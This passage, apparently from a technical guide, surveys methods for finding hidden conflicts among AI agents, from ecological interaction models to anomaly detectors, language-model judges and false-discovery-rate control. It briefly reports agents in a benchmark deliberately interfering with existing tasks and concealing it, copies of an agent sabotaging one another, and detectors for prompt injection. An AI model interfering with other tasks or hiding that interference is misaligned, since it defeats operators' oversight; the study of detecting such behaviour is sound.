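The choice of method matters most when data are scarce. In *MDSINE*, Bucci, Tzen and colleagues (2016) simulated ten species over 30 days, with an invading species arriving on day 10, and took between 8 and 27 samples. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a real interaction above an absent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Correlation scored at most 0.53. Two versions of ridge regression, which penalises large matrix entries, also recovered the network very poorly. Bayesian methods, which estimate how certain each interaction is, did much better.

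Bucci and colleagues then applied their software to data from mice that carried a known set of gut bacteria and were infected with *Clostridium difficile*. The software found strong evidence for 23 interactions. Earlier experiments had confirmed one of them, in which another bacterium inhibits *C. difficile*, which is encouraging but is little evidence for the other 22.

*Learning ecosystem-scale dynamics from microbiome data with MDSINE2* (Gibson, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor, which handles far larger communities. In a simulation of 141 kinds of bacteria, its median AUC for detecting interactions was 0.91, but the rank correlation between the true and estimated strengths was only 0.53, so it was much better at finding interactions than at measuring them. Two standard regressions recovered essentially nothing from the same data. However, Gibson and colleagues generated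 these data from a matrix that MDSINE2 had estimated from real mice, which probably favoured their method.

Complicated models do less well in tests on living communities. In *Inferring species interactions in ecological communities*, Carrara, Giometto, Seymour and colleagues (2015) studied 11 species of protists and rotifers, which are microscopic water creatures. They measured the species in pairs and used four methods to predict how all 11 would do together. A simple measure called relative yield predicted final biomass best, ahead of two Lotka-Volterra models. One of those models assumes that the species have reached equilibrium, which real communities may rarely do.

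Relative yield is a species' output alongside another species divided by its output alone. It is 35/50 = 0.70 for Report and 30/40 = 0.75 for Backup, and neither calculation requires a value for r. If every job needed the lock the whole time, only one agent could work at a time, and the two figures could sum to no more than 1. They sum to 1.45, so much of the agents' work goes on without the lock. Relative yield is a sensible starting point for a pair of agents, and many teams may need nothing more.

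In *Ecological Network Inference From Long-Term Presence-Absence Data*, Sander, Wootton and Allesina (2017) compared correlation with two more sophisticated methods on two natural ecosystems whose interactions field researchers had already mapped. Each method matched at least one of the known networks better than chance, but none did so in both ecosystems, and none was clearly the best. The data recorded only whether a species was present, which is more like a log of when agents were running than of what they finished.

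### Agents that are busy together

Blanchet, Cazelles and Gravel state their conclusion in the title of *Co-occurrence is not evidence of ecological interaction*. Two plants may grow in the same places only because both need wet soil. Likewise, agents with the same busy hours, such as Price-A and Scaler, may appear together in the logs without interacting.

Correlations between levels are just as unreliable. Fisher and Mehta simulated ten species from 100 starting points, for 1,000 time steps each, and found no obvious relationship between the correlations and the matrix that had generated the data. If A affects B and B affects C, then A and C will often be correlated even if they don't interact directly. A correlation is also the same in both directions, so it can't show that Backup harms Scaler while Scaler has no effect on Backup.

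A matrix estimated from changes over time avoids some of these errors, but only if it includes every agent that matters. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Microbial Community Models* analyses over a hundred model variants and concludes that researchers must measure every species to recover a full Lotka-Volterra model. *Identification of dynamic models of microbial communities* similarly finds that, for two species, measuring only one of them or only their total isn't enough. A marketplace that records every seller's sales is therefore better placed to estimate the matrix than a shop that sees only its own agents.

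### Too many entries and too little change

A model of *N* agents has *N* growth rates and *N*² matrix entries, so the shop's six agents need 42 values. Castro, Vida and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* that ordinary data contain too little information to estimate so many. When a species starts at one level and settles at another, about five numbers describe the whole curve, however often it is sampled. Six such curves provide about 30 numbers, fewer than the 42 needed. By this rough count, the model has too many parameters with about four or more species.

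Castro and colleagues also simulated small communities, added noise and fitted the model again. The fitted curves followed the data well even when some entries in the interaction matrix had the wrong sign. An operator therefore can't treat a good fit as proof that two agents are in conflict, since a matrix in which they help each other might fit about as well.

Fisher and Mehta, by contrast, report that LIMITS rarely got a sign wrong, probably because they had far more data, from ten starting points, and random shocks kept pushing their simulated species away from equilibrium. The argument about five numbers applies to a single smooth curve, but a log with fifty outages contains many recoveries, each of which adds information. Castro and colleagues accept that enough precise data would determine the entries, and they rely on counterexamples rather than a general proof.

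The amount of change in a log therefore matters more than its length. Gibson and colleagues disturbed their mice three times, with a high-fat diet and two antibiotics, and took an average of 76 samples from each mouse over 65 days. An operator can use outages, restarts and sales campaigns that happen anyway as disturbances, and a log records them without extra sampling. MDSINE2 gives each disturbance its own effect on growth so that responses to a shared trigger aren't mistaken for interactions. This requires a record of when each disturbance began and ended.

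Pausing one agent at a time also provides information, but only just enough to solve for the matrix. Suppose the shop records every agent's steady level with all six running, then again with each agent paused in turn. Once the shop has set r to 1, Report's row has six unknown entries. The normal period gives one equation for that row, and pausing each of the other five agents gives five more. That makes six equations for six unknowns, which leaves no spare measurement to average out the noise.

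*Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms* describes a laboratory study of this type, in which researchers removed species from a community one at a time. Because they had more interactions to estimate than removals to learn from, they added a penalty against overfitting and refitted the model to resampled data, which gave them a family of possible matrices. An operator can do the same and keep only the entries that have the same sign in nearly every matrix.

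Grouping reduces the number of entries much more. MDSINE2 sorts bacteria into modules whose members affect, and respond to, the rest of the community in the same way. For the 141 kinds of bacteria, this cut the number of parameters from 19,740 to 272 and made forecasts only slightly worse. A fleet of 100 agents may consist of six types, with agents of the same type sharing a model and instructions, so an operator could estimate 36 entries instead of 10,000. However, MDSINE2 assumes that members of a module don't affect one another. An operator who made the same assumption would miss any conflict between copies of the same agent, such as the one among the three copies that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment.

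### Why shares mislead

Suppose three agents each finish 10 jobs an hour, and then someone gives agent A a faster model.

| Agent | Jobs before | Jobs after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 33% | 60% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 33% | 20% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 33% | 20% |

B and C do as much work as before, but their shares fall from 33% to 20%. A regression that treated shares as amounts of work could easily make A appear to harm both.

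Ecologists often know only each species' share of a sample, not its absolute abundance, because the usual sequencing methods measure only shares. *Structural identifiability of the generalized Lotka–Volterra model for microbiome studies* (Remien, Eckwright and Ridenhour, 2021) shows that perfect measurements of those shares determine every growth rate, but determine the interactions only up to a common factor. In one example, two communities of three species have identical shares at all times, although one has interactions that are all 100 times stronger and populations that are 100 times smaller.

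In theory, shares preserve the signs and relative strengths of the interactions, provided the model treats the total as unknown and allows it to change. Remien and colleagues tested this on noisy simulated data, and most of their estimates were within about 20% of the true values. But they started the search near the true values and didn't let it move more than 40% away, so the test doesn't show that a search from scratch would succeed.

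Simpler methods assume that the total hardly changes. Fisher and Mehta consider this reasonable for a community of many species, where rises and falls roughly cancel out. The assumption fails in the example above, where the total goes from 30 to 50. Ordinary regression on shares also has no unique solution, because the shares always add up to 1 and any one of them can be calculated from the others. LIMITS avoids this by never including all the species at once.

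An operator can usually avoid this problem by recording counts instead of shares, since even a share of a queue is calculated from a number of jobs. Shares are informative only where the total is fixed. For example, if the agents always use up a daily allowance of 1,000 price lookups, every lookup Price-A gains is one that another agent loses.

### Whether agents fit the model

The model multiplies everything by x_i because living things reproduce, so twice as many bacteria produce twice as many offspring. An agent's output doesn't depend on its earlier output in this way. Suppose an outage cuts Report to 5 jobs an hour while it runs alone. With r = 1, the model predicts that Report will take about 4.4 hours to return to 45. A real agent would probably return to full speed with its next job. The model also implies that a species at zero stays at zero, but an operator can restart a stopped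 agent in seconds.

For agents that finish jobs, then, r may not mean anything, and a regression on growth rates would be fitting a process that doesn't exist. The relationship between steady levels can still be useful. For example, it predicts that if the shop limits Backup to 15 jobs an hour, Report will rise from 35 to 42.5. If the shop tries this and Report hardly improves, the harm probably doesn't depend on how many jobs Backup finishes, and the matrix is the wrong description.

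Reprogramming agents is a more serious problem. *mbDriver*, another method for bacteria, lists the model's main assumptions, including that growth rates and interactions are the same everywhere and that each interaction involves only two species. Giving an agent a new prompt or language model can change every entry in its row and column at once, so the operator has to estimate the matrix again from data collected after the change. Fisher and Mehta recommend at least *n*² time points for *n* species. For 100 agents that is 10,000 points, or nearly 14 months of hourly data, and few operators leave their agents unchanged for that long.

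The assumption that programs interact only in pairs can fail too. Report and Backup might run together without trouble until a third program takes most of the database connections. The matrix has no entry for a three-way combination, so the regression would spread the harm over several pairs.

Budgets fit the model better than jobs do, because the wealth of a trading agent that reinvests its profits grows in proportion to its current size, much like a population. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulated a stock market with three trading strategies and treated the wealth managed under each one as its population. Value investors bought when the price was below their estimate of the stock's worth, trend followers bought when the price was rising, and noise traders traded largely at random.

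For each pair of strategies, the researchers calculated how one strategy's average return changed when the other had more wealth. Near the market's equilibrium, every strategy gained when the others grew wealthier. When value investors held 55% of the wealth, trend followers still gained from value investors' growth but now reduced value investors' returns. The relationship had shifted from mutual benefit to exploitation, although neither strategy's rules had changed.

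Scholl and colleagues concluded that a simple Lotka-Volterra model was a poor approximation for their market, because it keeps the entries of the interaction matrix constant. Agents that share a server could behave similarly to that market, affecting one another strongly at noon and not at all at night. An operator should therefore estimate separate matrices for busy and quiet periods, if the log is long enough. Scholl and colleagues could also set the wealth of each strategy and rerun their simulation, which an operator can't do with only a log. They note that studies of real markets are rare because researchers seldom have records of who traded with whom.

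No published study seems to have fitted a Lotka-Volterra matrix to the logs of AI agents. The closest work borrows other ideas from ecology. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model whether a single population of agents that deploy more agents would grow or die out. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents do reproduce, but inside a simulated world.

Before trying the method, an operator should repeat the ecologists' test under its own conditions. The shop could invent a matrix for its six agents and simulate three months of job counts, with realistic noise and the usual number of outages. It would then estimate the matrix from those counts and check how many signs are correct. The simulated agents should recover from an outage as fast as the real ones do, because a simulation that obeys the Lotka-Volterra equations would make the method look better than it is.

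## Anomaly detection and language models that read logs

Most of the methods so far look for a pattern that somebody has described in advance, such as a revert or a price cut. Anomaly detection works without a description of the conflict, because a program learns what the log normally looks like and flags departures from it. Somebody then reads the flagged entries to work out what happened. Language models can do some of this reading, and an operator might also ask one to search the log for conflicts directly.

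### Three ways to learn what is normal

The simplest detectors count events. Suppose the invented shop's server count has changed about 36 times a day for three months, with most days between 30 and 42. The shop then adds Planner, the agent that sets the count to a forecast, and the average rises to 41. A single day with 41 changes wouldn't stand out. A change-point method looks for a lasting shift instead, for example by adding up small excesses from day to day:

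S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the day's count, *m* is the normal average (36), and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, say 2. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen limit, say 10. With 41 changes every day, S grows by 3 a day and reaches 12 on the fourth day. Before Planner arrived, S would keep falling back to zero, because an average day subtracts 2.

Event counts ignore order, so other detectors learn which events usually follow which. A well-known early example is DeepLog (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017). It reduces each log entry to a template, such as "server count set to *", and trains a neural network on normal logs to predict the next template from the last few. DeepLog flags an entry if its template isn't among the most likely predictions. To use such a network, the shop would have to group its events by object rather than by agent and feed in one object's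 events at a time.

A third group of detectors works on graphs in which the nodes are agents, tools or individual steps, and the arrows are messages, tool calls and hand-overs. A graph could show that Backup has started calling a tool that only Report used to call, even if both agents are as busy as before.

### Detectors for groups of agents

Most graph detectors for language-model agents come from security research. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early one. It starts from the agents' configuration, which shows which agents may call which others. A language model then lists normal and suspicious behaviour for each role, and security experts correct the list. As the agents run, the system checks their messages for attacks such as prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) and compares their routes through the graph with a library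 of attack paths.

He et al. staged attacks on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. Their system detected the attacks, but they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They write that the attacks on the email assistant followed the same paths as ordinary email, so the content of the messages probably mattered more than the shape of the graph. They name poor coordination between agents as a risk but didn't test for it.

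*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that learns only from normal runs. It turns each run into a graph, sorts 4,494 normal graphs into 150 groups, and flags a new run if its graph is too far from the nearest group. It caught 89.4% of 808 attacked or failed runs and raised false alarms on five of 562 normal ones (0.89%). These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the normal runs came from one collection and the attacked or failed runs from three others, so the detector could have partly learned to tell the collections apart. It did worst on agents' own failures and on indirect prompt injection, where the runs looked most like normal ones.

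In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for malicious agents by reading the language model's internal activity. They report an F1 of 0.94 against stealthy attacks, but an operator who has only logs can't use this method.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions taken by groups of agents solving escape-room puzzles. The puzzles had known answers, so a program could label every action as right or wrong, and about 20% were wrong. The table gives the best AUC for each kind of training. AUC here is the probability that the detector ranks a wrong action above a correct one.

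| What the detector learned from | Best method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these logs | Language model, prompted directly | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, a general graph detector | 0.70 |
| A few labelled anomalies (5%) | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Labels for every action | XGBoost, which uses a table of features | 0.88 |

G-Safeguard is a graph detector for language-model agents. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes it as looking for harmful agents and isolating them. An operator searching for hidden conflicts starts with no labelled examples, so the first two rows are the relevant ones. Even in those rows, the choice of method matters, since another graph detector, TAM, scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

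Ma and colleagues also found that detectors scored 0.51 on average, little better than chance, at spotting mistakes in choosing which puzzle to attempt next. Such a choice can look reasonable at the time and turn out badly later, as can most actions in a hidden conflict.

None of these studies tested for conflict between well-meaning agents with separate tasks. In the escape rooms, all the agents work on the same puzzle, and an anomaly is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they treat runaway retries and broken hand-overs as abnormal. But each graph they score covers one user's request, and Scaler and Saver never work on the same request. The shop could instead draw one graph per shared object per day, but it would have to test whether the detector still worked.

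### When the conflict is part of normal

The server count changed 36 times a day because Scaler and Saver kept undoing each other's changes. Their conflict began before the shop recorded its baseline, so the detector learned to treat it as normal.

| Period | Changes per day | Alarm | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 36 | None; this is the baseline | Scaler and Saver are in conflict |
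| Early April | 36 | None | The conflict continues |
| Mid-April | 41 | On the fourth day | Planner has joined the conflict |
| May | 4 | On the first day, if the shop also watches for falls | Somebody has fixed the conflict |

When the baseline includes the conflict, the largest departure from normal comes when the conflict ends. The other two forms of detection have the same weakness. A network trained on these logs would predict a cut by Saver after each of Scaler's rises. A detector that sorts normal runs into groups might put a daily conflict in its own group. Zhang and colleagues assume that a representative set of normal runs is available, but nobody can remove a conflict from that set until they know it is there. On Wikipedia, Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits for two and a half years, long enough for the conflict to be present throughout almost any baseline period.

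Retraining a detector on recent logs can also make it stop flagging a continuing problem. If the shop retrains its detector every week on the latest three months of logs, the higher count after Planner's arrival gradually becomes normal, and the alarm may stop before anyone investigates it.

Anomaly detection is much better at finding conflicts that start after the baseline. It can catch a new agent, changed instructions or an updated language model, provided the change affects what the detector measures. It also gives an approximate date. If the alarm goes off on 14 April and the shop's register shows that Planner started on the 11th, the operator can start by looking at Planner. A sales campaign that began the same day could cause the same alarm, so the operator still has to read the events.

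For older conflicts, the shop can use a baseline from before the newer agent existed. If Saver started in November, the October log shows how often Scaler changed the count without Saver running. The shop can also compare copies of an agent on different systems, as Google did with its programs, but this doesn't help if every copy has the same conflict.

A fixed rule needs no baseline. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* uses a rule that flags a value if one agent reads it and a different agent then changes it. The paper found this pattern in none of the sessions without shared data, in 15% of a realistic mix of sessions, and in about 90–100% of sessions built around a shared workspace. It notes that much of this contrast follows from the rule's definition. The rule also flags harmless changes, so it is better for choosing which logs to review than for identifying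 conflicts.

He et al. derive normal behaviour from the agents' configuration, so a conflict doesn't count as normal just because it has gone on for a long time. But the configuration permits both Scaler and Saver to set the server count, so a permission check would approve every change they make to it.

### Asking a language model to label events

A language model can compare what an agent did with what another agent was supposed to achieve, which a count can't do. The model needs the relevant events in one place. For the server count, the shop could give the model the changes made between 09:00 and 10:00, both agents' instructions and the number of visitors.

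The model should be asked a narrow question, such as whether Saver's cut at 09:20 set back Scaler's task or Scaler would have needed more servers at 09:40 anyway. It should be free to answer "can't tell". If it answers that the cut did set back the task, it should have to cite the identifiers of the events it relied on. A simple program can then check that those events exist, concern the same object and involve both agents. This check catches invented evidence, but the model could still reason badly from real events.

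When the log is too large to label in full, the shop should sample stretches of an object's history rather than single actions, because Saver's cut looks sensible on its own. The shop can also ask a language model the same question several times. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language models diagnosed failures well when researchers sampled several answers at a high temperature, which makes answers more varied, and accepted more than one valid explanation. If the answers about Saver differ, a person should read the case.

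The cost depends mainly on how often the model reads each event. Suppose, for illustration, that an event takes 200 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and the model costs $1 per million tokens. Reading a million events once would then cost $200, excluding the cost of the answers.

| What the model reads | Cost for a million events |
|---|---|
| Every event once | $200 |
| Every pair of agents separately, with 6 agents | $1,000 |
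| Every pair of agents separately, with 1,000 agents | About $200,000 |
| 500 suspicious stretches of 40 events each | $4 |

With six agents, each event belongs to five pairs, so the model reads it five times. With a thousand agents, it reads each event 999 times. The last row assumes that a cheaper search has picked out the suspicious stretches. Ma and colleagues found that detectors based on language models cost about a hundred times as much as conventional ones. Language models are also slower, so *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests using fast rules as a first filter. Conflicts that the filter misses never reach the model.

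### The judges in ClashBench

*ClashBench*, the benchmark in which agents often took resources that were already in use, used three language-model judges to label the agents' behaviour, all running Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code. The first labelled whether an agent had deliberately interfered with the existing task. The second labelled whether the agent's final answer had concealed the interference, in cases where it succeeded. The third labelled whether the agent had recognised the conflict, reported it and left the decision to the user.

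The interference judge received the full record of one run and a "target card" that identified the existing task and the resource it held. It had to link the agent's action to that resource through something concrete, such as a process number, a file path or a lock, and could cite up to three short excerpts. It also had to treat the record as evidence and never as instructions. Operators should copy this rule because agents' logs contain many commands addressed to language models.

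The study's manual checks covered 50 randomly sampled cases for each of the first two judges. The interference judge was right in 98% of its cases and the concealment judge in 100%. With samples this small, the usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 90% to nearly 100% for the interference judge and from 93% to 100% for the concealment judge. According to the study, independent checks by several people would still be valuable.

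These are good results, but the judges had a much easier task than an operator searching a log. The benchmark's builders had created a conflict in every run, and the target card named the contested resource in advance. Even a 2% error rate would produce 20,000 wrong labels in a million cases, which could outnumber the real conflicts if those are rare.

The interference judge was also instructed to exclude accidental damage and count only deliberate attempts to displace the existing task or override its claim. Saver removes servers because they are idle, not to displace Scaler's work, so a judge given the same prompt would probably label every cut harmless. To find hidden conflicts, the operator has to ask the judge about the effect on the other agent's task, regardless of intent.

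### Finding the agent at fault in a failed run

In research on failure attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible for the failure. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, with 184 failed runs. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. With GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the agent that caused the failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step that caused it was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

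Results have improved a lot since then. The table shows how often each method identifies the right step, in percent. The shorter logs average about 9 steps and the longer ones about 29.

| Method | Shorter logs | Longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 50.8 | 35.7 |
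| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| ReCast, trained on other logs | 45.4 | 33.3 |

The results for the three newer models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Opus 5 also named the right agent in 66.7% of the shorter logs and 82.1% of the longer ones. The paper's percentages for the longer logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test apparently included only 28 of those logs. If so, a single log changes a score by 3.6 points, and the order of the top models means little.

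*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called EMFA. It traces how information passes from step to step, selects up to four possible causes of the failure, and asks a language model whether fixing each one would have prevented it. A separate check looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Without this check, EMFA's accuracy on the shorter logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. These loops are the closest thing in this research to a revert cycle, although the agents in them are working on a shared task.

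*ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) tested its method on four benchmarks. On two of them, the method found the right step in 84% and 91% of runs after training on other runs from the same benchmark. On the other two, Who&When and TraceElephant, it had trained on a different dataset and found the right step in only 27–45% of runs. Part of the gap comes from the benchmarks, because GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time without such training, also scored 54–64% on the first two and 16–32% on the others. An operator with no labelled failures should still expect results closer to *ReCast*'s lower figures.

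Looking for a single culprit may also be a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of over 1,600 traces in which poor coordination and faulty system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. When two agents both acted reasonably but the system still failed, a correct diagnosis would have to identify the combination of their actions as the cause.

### From one trace to a whole log

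All these benchmarks start after someone has noticed a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents TraceElephant, defines accuracy as the share of failed runs for which the model names the right agent or step, so the model is never tested on a run where nothing is at fault. In a search of the shop's log, the right answer would nearly always be "no conflict here", so a model that always named an agent could score well on the benchmark and still be useless for the search.

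The benchmarks also put all the evidence in one place. But Scaler's and Saver's records each look sensible alone, and finding their conflict is mostly a matter of choosing which records to combine.

Tools for developers have a similar limit. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *InconLens* that most of these tools show one run at a time. Their system lines up repeated runs of the same task at shared milestones, so a person can see where a failed run diverged from a successful one. This might help the shop discover that Report fails on nights when it has to wait for the lock. The system wouldn't line up Report with Backup, because their tasks share no milestones.

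A model's verdicts can be useful in bulk even if many of them are wrong. In the original Who&When study, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the longer logs, despite getting many single runs wrong. The shop could have a model label many stretches of the log and rank pairs of agents by their share of "yes" answers. This would average out random errors but not consistent ones. If the model treats every planned hand-over as interference, Report and Backup will rank near the top because of their nightly archive, however many nights of logs the model reads.

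## Counting false alarms and missed conflicts

A detector that correctly clears 99% of harmless pairs can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 200 agents, which form 19,900 pairs, and 40 of those pairs are in conflict. A detector with 90% recall finds 36 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 199 of the 19,860 pairs that are not in conflict. Only 36 of the 235 alarms are then real, so precision is 15%.

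| False-alarm rate | Real conflicts found | False alarms | Precision | Checking time at 30 minutes per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 993 | 3.5% | 515 hours |
| 1% | 36 | 199 | 15% | 118 hours |
| 0.1% | 36 | 20 | 64% | 28 hours |
| 0.05% | 36 | 10 | 78% | 23 hours |

Better recall hardly improves precision. If the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate found all 40 conflicts, its precision would rise only from 15% to 17%.

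The argument comes from Axelsson's computer security paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even with perfect recall, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of only 66%, and 1 in 1,000 about 2%. He also cited research on power stations and factories that suggests most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

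The problem gets worse as a fleet grows, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. With 400 agents there are 79,800 pairs. If the number of conflicts only doubles, to 80, the same detector's precision falls from 15% to 8%.

An operator can raise the base rate by examining only the pairs that are more likely to conflict. Suppose 1,500 of the 19,900 pairs share an object or a performance indicator, and these include 38 of the 40 conflicts. Searching only those pairs would find about 34 conflicts and produce about 15 false alarms, for a precision of 70%. That calculation assumes false alarms are equally common in all pairs. In practice, agents that share an object interact in many harmless ways, so most of the 199 false alarms may come from these 1,500 pairs.

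Repeating the search also adds false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per search, a weekly search would produce about 500 a year, but each of the 40 conflicts can be discovered only once. The operator could require a pair to raise an alarm in two separate weeks. If errors were independent, this would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01% and leave about 32 real conflicts and 2 false alarms. But a false alarm caused by a fixed schedule will return every week, so the gain is smaller.

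Nobody knows the base rate in advance, but the operator can estimate precision by checking a random sample of alarms. If 8 of 50 are real conflicts, precision is about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 29%. Precision can be much lower; for example, about 0.5% of the reverts between Wikipedia's bots, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

The operator uses the scrambled logs to calculate a p-value for each pair, which is the probability that a pair with no link would score at least as high as this one. The p-value is the number of scrambled logs in which the pair scored at least as high as in the real log, plus one, divided by the total number of scrambled logs plus one. Flagging every pair with a p-value below 0.05 would flag about 5% of unlinked pairs. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold to 0.05 divided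 by the number of tests. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real effects.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a compromise. The false discovery rate is the average share of false findings among everything that a search accepts. Their procedure keeps it below a chosen limit *q*:

1. Choose *q*, say 10%.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
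3. Give the p-value at rank *i* a threshold of *i* × *q* / *m*.
4. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its threshold.
5. Accept the pair at that rank and every pair above it in the list.

Suppose the invented shop tests ten pairs of agents:

| Rank | Pair | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaler and Saver | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
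| 2 | Report and Backup | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Price-A and Price-B | 0.032 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Backup and Scaler | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Price-A and Scaler | 0.060 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 6 | Saver and Price-B | 0.110 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | Report and Scaler | 0.240 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | Saver and Backup | 0.450 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | Report and Price-A | 0.620 | 0.09 | No | No |
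| 10 | Report and Price-B | 0.880 | 0.10 | No | No |

The shop accepts four pairs. The pair Price-A and Price-B misses its own threshold, but the procedure accepts it because the pair at rank 4 passes. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would accept only the first two pairs. Benjamini and Hochberg's example had 15 comparisons between two treatments for heart attacks. At the 5% level, three differences were significant under Bonferroni, and their procedure added a fourth, a lower death rate.

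The p-values test only whether two agents are linked, so a pair that cooperates counts as a correct finding. A list with a false discovery rate of 10% could therefore consist mostly of planned hand-overs, and the shop shouldn't conclude that 90% of its accepted pairs are in conflict.

Large fleets also need many scrambled logs. With 1,000 of them, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. With 19,900 pairs and a *q* of 10%, the procedure would then accept no pairs unless about 200 of them scored higher in the real log than in every scrambled log. The operator would need about 5,500 scrambled logs to be able to accept as few as 36 pairs.

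### When the pairs are not independent

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the false discovery rate when tests are independent, but tests on pairs of agents are not. In a fleet of 200, Scaler would belong to 199 pairs, so one unusual week for Scaler could change 199 p-values at once. A trigger shared by several agents can affect even more p-values.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that the limit still holds under a form of positive dependence, in which a high score on one test makes high scores on the others more likely. For any other kind of dependence, the paper divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. With ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and the shop would accept only Scaler and Saver. With 19,900 tests it is about 10.5, which would discard many real conflicts.

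The original procedure can exceed its limit on the false discovery rate when two-sided tests are correlated, even if their scores are normally distributed. A two-sided test flags both unusually high and unusually low scores, as an operator does when looking for both excitation and inhibition. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) proves this failure is possible, with an example in which the limit is 1% and the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%. The model GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof. Many statisticians had believed for two decades that the procedure was safe for such tests.

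An excess that small hardly matters to an operator. The variation from one log to the next matters more. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests of which 10% had a real effect. The standard deviation of the false share was 13% of its expected value without correlation and 58% with a typical correlation of 0.1, although the average hardly changed. With a limit of 10%, one list might therefore contain 4% false findings and the next 14%. Sun's theory doesn't cover very rare effects, so the results could be worse for a fleet in which 0.2% of pairs are in conflict.

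An operator can estimate the number of false alarms by running the entire search on scrambled logs and counting the alarms. Each scrambled log should use a single new set of times for Scaler in all of its 199 pairs, to preserve the dependence between pairs that share an agent. Suppose the search raises 50 alarms on the real log and an average of 10 on 100 scrambled logs, with counts ranging from 2 to 35. The operator's best guess is that chance produced about 10 of the 50 alarms, but it could easily have produced many more.

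### Choosing what to scramble

A null model should break the link between two agents and preserve everything else that affects the score. Suppose Price-A and Scaler work only from 09:00 to 17:00, and each is active in 48 of the 96 five-minute intervals in that period. If they act independently, they will both be active in about 24 intervals. If an operator builds the null model by moving each agent's actions to random times across the whole 24 hours, the agents will share an average of only 8 intervals, and almost never more than 16. The real 24 would look like strong evidence of a link. If 100 of the 200 agents kept these hours, the search would flag nearly all of their 4,950 pairs. Moving each action only within its own hour avoids this mistake.

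An operator can also preserve too much of the original timing when scrambling the logs. If Scaler usually responds to Saver after 20 minutes, moving each action by a few seconds leaves that pattern in the scrambled logs, so the real log no longer stands out from them.

Different searches need different null models:

| Search for | Scramble | Keep | False alarms if the operator doesn't keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
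| Reverts | Which agent made each change | The sequence of values and each agent's number of changes | Settings that rise and fall with demand |
| Influence | The times of actions within each hour | Each agent's number of actions per hour | Agents with the same busy hours |
| Undercutting | Which week of one agent's prices to compare with the other's | The number, size and time of day of price changes | Agents that change their prices very often |
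| Lock contention | When each job starts, within its permitted period | The length of each job | Long jobs, which overlap with many others anyway |

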